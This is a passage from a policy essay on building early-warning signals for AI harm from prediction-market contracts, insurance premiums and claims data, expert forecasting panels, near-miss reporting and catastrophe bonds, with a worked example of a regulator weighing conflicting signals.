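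Inspections also give the official some of the independent information she needs to interpret later prices. This is a strong reason to prefer Greenspan's approach, in which yields prompt closer monitoring, over an automatic sanction. The Hart and Zingales plan also requires the regulator to run a test before it can take over the bank.

### Whether insurance has the same problem

The paradox can affect insurance, but insurers have different incentives from people who buy event contracts. A trader who has bought contracts on an incident loses money if the regulator prevents it, while an insurer that has sold a hospital a policy keeps the premium and has fewer claims to pay. An insurer that discovers a fault therefore has a reason to tell the regulator as well as to raise its price.

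Most premiums are fixed for a year, so the prospect of regulatory action affects them mainly at renewal. If insurers expect the regulator to act whenever premiums for a diagnostic system pass some level, they may charge only for the smaller risk that would remain after it acts, and the premium may never reach that level.

Intervention can also change who is liable for the harm. Suppose a diagnostic system has a 30% chance of causing $1 million of injuries this year, and the patients would have a 20% chance of winning compensation. Expected claims are $60,000. The regulator orders a repair that cuts the chance of injury to 5%, but it also publishes its finding that the system was faulty, which raises the patients' chance of winning to 80%. Expected claims are now $40,000, a third lower than before, while expected harm has fallen by five-sixths.

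Claims could even rise if patients injured in earlier years use the finding to sue. The danger and the intervention would then both push premiums up, so a high premium would be a clearer sign of trouble at the start. But premiums might stay high after the repair, and an official who took them as evidence of continuing danger would intervene again unnecessarily.

### Developers who want a low price

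A developer that expects a high price to bring inspectors has a reason to keep the price low, even if it loses money trading. In the earlier example, a developer who sold contracts through a friend to hide a 15% danger expected to lose about $58 in a thin market. If buyers wanted 10,000 contracts at each price, the expected loss would be $5,500. If an inspection would delay a launch and cost the company $1 million, avoiding it would be worth far more than either trading loss.

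When someone manipulates a contract's price downward, informed traders would normally profit by buying the contract. But if their purchases push the price above the regulator's threshold, the regulator intervenes and the contract loses most of its value. This risk discourages them from correcting the price.

In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) tested how much damage a determined manipulator could do. Eight students traded on imperfect clues about which of two events would happen. Others watched the market and used it to decide which event to invest in. In most periods of one session, an extra trader knew which event would happen, had a third of the market's money and earned more when the observers invested in the wrong event. The correlation between the average price and the best possible estimate was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without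 manipulators, and 0.02 in the session with them.

The experiment deliberately favoured the manipulators, who didn't have to care about trading losses, and there was only one such session. Still, a large AI company could probably ignore a loss of a few thousand dollars. Deck and colleagues found that the manipulators mainly distorted completed trades, while unfilled offers remained informative. An official who suspects that a developer is holding the price down should therefore look at unfilled offers as well as the last traded price.

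Without making its model any less dangerous, a developer can lower its total insurance premium, often legally, by buying less cover, accepting a larger deductible or insuring itself through a captive (an insurer it owns). If regulators used premiums to choose whom to inspect, the companies with the most to hide would have another reason to buy as little outside insurance as possible.

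## How a usable signal could be built

A regulator who wants a public price on AI harm would have to help create it by publishing numbers that contracts can settle on, paying somebody to trade, or requiring insurers to report what they already know.

### A specimen contract

The contract on California's incident count was the easiest of the five invented contracts to defend. It settles according to the second yearly summary that the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce under SB 53, due in January 2028.

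| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the office's second annual summary count at least five critical safety incidents? |
| Source | The first version that the office publishes. Later corrections, news reports and developers' statements do not count. |
| Threshold | Five. If the summary gives a range, the lower number decides. |
| Payout | $1 for yes, nothing for no |
| Trading | February 1 to December 31, 2027 |
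| Deadline | March 31, 2028. If no summary with a usable number has appeared by then, the exchange reverses every trade and refunds all stakes and fees. |
| Disputes | The exchange announces a result one business day after publication. Traders have three business days to object. Three reviewers without positions, two of them from outside the exchange, decide within ten business days and may consider only the text of the summary. |
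| Barred traders | Staff of the office, frontier developers and testing firms, their households, and anyone who has seen an incident report |
| Position limit | 10,000 contracts per person |

The exchange would have to justify these terms in its filing. In July 2026 CFTC staff objected to exchanges using one template to certify many variations of a contract, according to Unchained's *CFTC Warns Exchanges Against Template-Style Self-Certifications for Event Contracts*. Staff can't tell from such a filing whether the exchange has checked each data source and settlement method. A similar contract based on New York's reports would therefore need its own analysis.

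The contract could settle exactly as written and still mislead, because it counts reports, not incidents. Suppose eight incidents happen in an average year and developers report half of them. The summary then counts four on average, and if incidents are independent, the chance of five or more is about 37%. Suppose incidents then double to 16 a year, but company lawyers read the law more narrowly and developers report only a quarter. The average count is still four, so a perfectly informed trader would still pay 37 cents. If there were instead eight incidents a year and developers reported all of them, the right price would be 90 cents, although nothing had become more dangerous.

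The state could correct for underreporting by inspecting a random sample of developers' internal logs each year and publishing the share of incidents they had failed to report. It would probably need new powers to do so. A backlog at the office could also lower the count, since the summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed.

The contract would be most useful to regulators in Texas or Brussels, who don't see California's reports.

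### Paying somebody to trade

A contract like this would attract few traders, so a sponsor could pay a market maker, a firm that always offers to buy and sell. Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's market, also devised an automatic version that shows what this costs. Its price rises with each purchase, and a buyer who moves the price from *p* to *q* pays

*b* × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*))

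The sponsor chooses *b*, which sets how hard the price is to move. With *b* at $10,000, pushing a contract from 4 cents to 15 costs $1,217. If 4% is the true chance, an activist who does this should expect to lose about $640, compared with $58 in the thin market described earlier. If 15% is the true chance, an analyst who makes the same purchases should expect to make about $950, enough to pay for a day or two of research. The sponsor can lose at most about $32,000 if the incident happens and about $400 if it doesn't.

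That is cheap for a public agency, but a market maker guarantees only that there is a price. If no informed trader takes part, the official will see only the sponsor's opening guess.

An exchange may run such an incentive programme once it has filed the terms with the CFTC. In August 2026 the agency's staff signalled closer scrutiny of these filings (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026, *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets*). Finance Magnates' *CFTC Puts Prediction-Market Rewards Under the Microscope* reports that a material change requires a new filing and restarts a ten-business-day review, so a sponsor couldn't adjust its payments every week.

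### Panels of vetted experts

A closed market would let an agency choose its traders. The CFTC's March notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires registration for markets that offer swaps or futures to the general public. But US law also generally confines swaps between ordinary individuals to registered exchanges, so even a closed cash market for fifty engineers would probably need special permission.

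A forecasting panel is simpler. Each expert gives a probability, and the agency pays more for more accurate forecasts, as measured by the Brier score. Thirty experts who each spend two hours a month at $150 an hour would cost $108,000 a year, plus staff and bonuses. Unlike a market price, their forecasts can come with explanations. The experts could also read confidential incident reports if the law allowed it, since nobody on the panel would be trading against the public.

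Forecasts of catastrophes are harder to reward because the agency may never find out who was right. In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the **Bayesian truth serum**, a way to reward honest answers even when the truth can't be checked. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than the panel predicted. Suppose 30% of the panel says the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe is above 1%, but the typical prediction was 20%. Experts who said it was above 1% earn ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41 points, and the rest lose 0.13. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the others' answers.

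In theory, members of a large panel do best by answering honestly, because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. But the method only rewards honesty, so it can't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares.

### Who gets to see the trades

On November 23, 2026, the CFTC approved a data-reporting rule for event contracts whose traders put up in advance everything they could lose. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Made Prediction Markets Permanent. Now Every Trader Gets a File*, sets out what exchanges must supply:

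- To the public, the time, price and size of each trade, as soon as technically practicable.
- To the CFTC by noon on the next business day, each settled contract's outcome and the data source that decided it.
- To the CFTC by 9 a.m. each day, files with every customer's name, contact details, occupation and employer, and the name of anyone who guarantees the account or holds at least a 10% financial interest in it.

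The first parts of the rule apply from January 29, 2027, according to Tupikova. Exchanges have 12 months from publication, or until about the end of November 2027, to start the files on customers. Until now, exchanges had to hand over identifying data only if they kept it, as Breen notes in *CFTC Proposes Employer, Occupation Reporting Requirement for Prediction Market Traders*.

Small positions may be visible too. The CFTC's proposal set a default reporting level of 25 contracts, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Futures Reporting Regime for Event Contracts*. At 15 cents each, 25 contracts are worth $3.75.

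An AI agency will have to request the files from the CFTC, which may share such records with other federal and state agencies that want them for their own work and keep them confidential. The agency should negotiate the terms before it needs the files. It will rarely need names, but it will need to know how many accounts were behind a price rise, how old those accounts are, and whether their owners work for an AI company, a hospital or neither.

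The files could also discourage some useful traders. A worried engineer who might have bet anonymously now has to give her employer's name to the exchange.

### What insurers could report

Insurers already answer questions about hypothetical disasters. After September 11, Congress created the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the Treasury shares extreme losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an attack and asks insurers what they would pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week.

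*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes surveying insurers about AI catastrophes, as is already done for terrorism. All but the smallest insurers have had to answer the terrorism survey since 2017, and at least 90% respond. A contractor combines the answers and removes the insurers' names. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

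The exercise would help governments prepare, but it estimates the size of a loss, not its likelihood. An insurer that would pay $2 billion for an attack gives the same answer whether the chance is 1% or 10%. For early warning, supervisors would have to collect different information, and more often. Each quarter, they would ask insurers what premiums, limits and deductibles they offered for AI risks, which applications they refused, what claims customers notified, and which AI systems were involved. Refusals and new claims can change within days, long before average premiums do. State supervisors could probably require such reports under their existing powers, as they already do once a year for cyber insurance.

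Allen wants state supervisors, with help from federal agencies, to identify which AI losses businesses can't insure. He would also set a deadline for insurers to declare, for each line of business, whether their policies cover AI, exclude it or don't mention it. The declarations would make later changes in coverage much easier to interpret. He accepts that they would also prompt some new exclusions, so an official should ignore the first wave of those.

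A shared claims database would reveal trends that no single insurer can see. Suppose one AI system causes an average of 20 claims a month across the market, and an insurer with a 5% share receives one of them. If the rate doubles, that insurer would receive two on average. But it would have received two or more in about a quarter of months at the old rate, so it learns almost nothing. The database would show about 40 claims instead of 20, an increase that would almost never happen by chance.

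*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the Closed Claims Project as a precedent. In the 1980s American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on finished malpractice cases and found that many of the worst injuries involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. The files were useful for setting safety standards, but malpractice cases often take years to finish. A database of AI claims should therefore record each claim when the customer first reports it.

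Insurance claims also don't record near misses. To collect these, Allen recommends a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the federal standards agency, though reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. He models it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. That system removes identifying details and gives people who report some protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers send it tens of thousands of reports a year.

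Allen argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities because they don't show attackers what to do. That is true of an invented medical code, but less true of a trick that makes an agent send out patients' records, so the database would need to delay or edit some reports.

### Compulsory cover for frontier developers

Frontier developers now mostly bear their own losses. A law could create a price for the risk of catastrophic harm by requiring them to insure against it. The law would have to forbid them to rely only on captives, which are insurers they own, because the price would then still be their own estimate. Insurers told Trout that annual premiums would be 6% to 10% of the coverage limit, so $300 million of cover would cost a developer $18 million to $30 million a year.

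Supporters hope insurers will supervise developers as well as charge them premiums. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes for Regulation* argues that government regulators generally have no information advantage and aren't paid for performance, while an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think it is misleading to expect insurance to replace safety regulation or add much to it, though they accept that insurers try to stop customers from becoming careless once they have cover. An insurer can protect itself by raising prices, lowering limits or excluding a loss, and none of these makes the product safer. If it pays for research on better safeguards, its competitors can copy the results.

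The objection is also a problem for early warning, because an insurer that can exclude a danger has little reason to study it. A compulsory policy would need to forbid most exclusions, but insurers might then refuse to sell it.

Abraham is more optimistic that insurers will offer cover. Allen quotes a May 2026 article in which Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predict that worries about insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." That prediction is compatible with his other view, since cyber insurance became a large market without improving security much.

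If commercial insurers won't sell enough cover, developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own together. Because each member would help pay for the others' accidents, members would have a reason to inspect one another. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage to give them the same incentive. Competitors might well know where to look for faults, but they would also want to keep any scandal private. The law should therefore make the mutual tell the regulator whenever it raises a member's premium or restricts that member's cover. With perhaps ten members, the regulator would have no trend to analyse, but it could link each change to one company.

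### Public backstops and catastrophe bonds

Allen recommends preparing a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 for nuclear power. In the version he takes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million. An industry-funded pool would pay the next losses, up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only above that. He prefers this to the federal terrorism insurance programme because the report warns that that programme works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness.

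The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, has a different objection to copying the terrorism programme. In a comment on cyber insurance, it points out that Congress designed that programme to reverse an exclusion, and asks for a separate reinsurance programme that concentrates on risks insurers already cover (FDD, 2026). AI has both problems, since some insurers exclude it and others offer too little cover.

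A government backstop weakens the price signal from private insurance but doesn't eliminate it. The price of insuring the first $500 million of losses should still rise when a $20 billion disaster becomes more likely, because any larger disaster would also cause those first losses. The government's own fee may be less informative. Under the original Price-Anderson Act, the fee depended on a reactor's power, so it couldn't rise when an operator became careless.

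Catastrophe bonds for AI exist only as proposals, as far as is publicly known. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes bonds to cover extreme risks that ordinary insurance can't handle and to push developers towards stricter safety standards. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) focuses on present-day systems. Under its proposal, developers whose systems were more harmful or less predictable would have to pay investors higher yields.

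These bonds would be an expensive source of warnings. At the 10-percentage-point premium in the earlier example, $100 million of bonds would cost the sponsor $10 million a year, though the sponsor would also get insurance cover. Investors would have no past AI catastrophes to study, and even cyber bonds, which have a longer history, still trade very little.

### What else the money could buy

The costs below are rough and the lead times are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these designs on AI.

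| Design | Yearly cost | Legal position in the US | Likely lead time | Harm it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident contract with a market maker | Up to about $32,000 per contract in subsidy | Probably lawful now | Little for California, perhaps months for others | Rare large incidents |
| Expert panel | $108,000 plus staff and bonuses | Lawful now | Weeks or months, if the experts are good | Any, but catastrophe forecasts are hard to check |
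| Quarterly insurer reports and claims database | Perhaps $5 million | States could probably require them | Weeks for refusals, months for claims | Small losses, and faults in one system |
| Compulsory cover | $18 million to $30 million per developer | New law | Unknown | Large incidents up to the limit |
| Public backstop | Little until a catastrophe | New law | None by itself | None by itself |
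| Catastrophe bond | $10 million per $100 million | Probably possible now | Days in theory | Catastrophes with a clear trigger |

An agency with $5 million a year should spend most of it on near-miss reports and insurers' data. A near-miss report describes a fault that somebody can fix, while a contract's price suggests only that one may exist. The price could still help the agency notice missing reports. If traders expect eight incidents and developers have reported two by November, the agency has a reason to ask developers for their logs.

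Audits cost far more, but they are better for finding a hidden fault in a particular model because auditors can test it and read internal records. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would give the federal agency that licenses and oversees auditors $100 million a year, and developers would pay for the audits separately. Allen supports licensed auditors, an idea that came from Fathom, which funded his paper. Gabriel Weil, who co-wrote the catastrophe-bond proposal, objects that developers would shop for lenient auditors, as banks shopped for credit ratings before 2008. Allen replies that a public licence and a ban on auditors owning shares in their clients would limit this. These rules would help, but an auditor would still depend on the developer for its next contract. The agency could use market prices and refusals of cover to decide which audits to repeat with an auditor it picks itself.

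Prices add less to a whistleblower's complaint. If an engineer hands over failed test results, the agency should investigate even if the contract trades at 2 cents. If the complaint is vague, a price rise before it became public would support it only weakly.

A public price is mainly a benchmark for an expert panel's forecasts. The agency could compare the Brier scores of the panel and the price over several years, then stop paying for whichever did worse.

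### When the signals disagree

Suppose an official is responsible for a scan-reading system that many hospitals use. She normally estimates a 2% chance of a severe incident each quarter. One Monday, her dashboard shows the changes below. The percentages for how often she would see such changes are invented.

| Signal | Change | Before an incident | In a quiet quarter | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
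| Price of a contract on incidents with the system | 4 cents to 15 cents | 70% | 10% | × 7 |
| Insurers' refusals to cover hospitals that use it | 2 in 40 applications to 9 in 40 | 40% | 10% | × 4 |
| Near-miss reports | 30 a month to 12 | 30% | 60% | × 0.5 |

Two signals point to a higher risk and one to a lower risk. The starting chance of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. If the signals are independent, the odds rise to 14 to 49, or a 22% chance. If traders and insurers have just read the same article, the regulator should count only the stronger of their two signals, which gives odds of 3.5 to 49, or about 7%.

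An inspection costs $200,000 and would prevent half of the expected harm from a $10 million incident, so it is worth making if the chance is above 4%. She has written down her rule in advance:

1. Spend one day looking for a harmless explanation of each alarming signal. Drop any signal that has one, and count signals with a common origin once.
2. If the remaining estimate is above 4%, inspect. If it is between 2% and 4%, send the vendor questions with a five-day deadline. Otherwise, keep watching.
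3. Never treat a fall in near-miss reports as good news until the vendor has confirmed that its reporting process hasn't changed. If an inspection isn't already due, ask.
4. Order a withdrawal only on the basis of what documents or inspectors reveal.

On Tuesday she learns that the exchange reworded the contract on Friday so that minor injuries now count. That explains the price, so she stops counting it as evidence. The refusals came from five insurers with different reinsurers, and all five mention the system's September update. The refusals and the near-miss reports together put the odds at 2 to 49, a probability of 3.9%, so she writes to the vendor.

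The vendor replies that in September it moved the near-miss form to a separate website with its own password. The fall in reports is therefore not evidence of fewer near misses, and the odds rise to 4 to 49, or 7.5%. She sends inspectors, who start with the September update.
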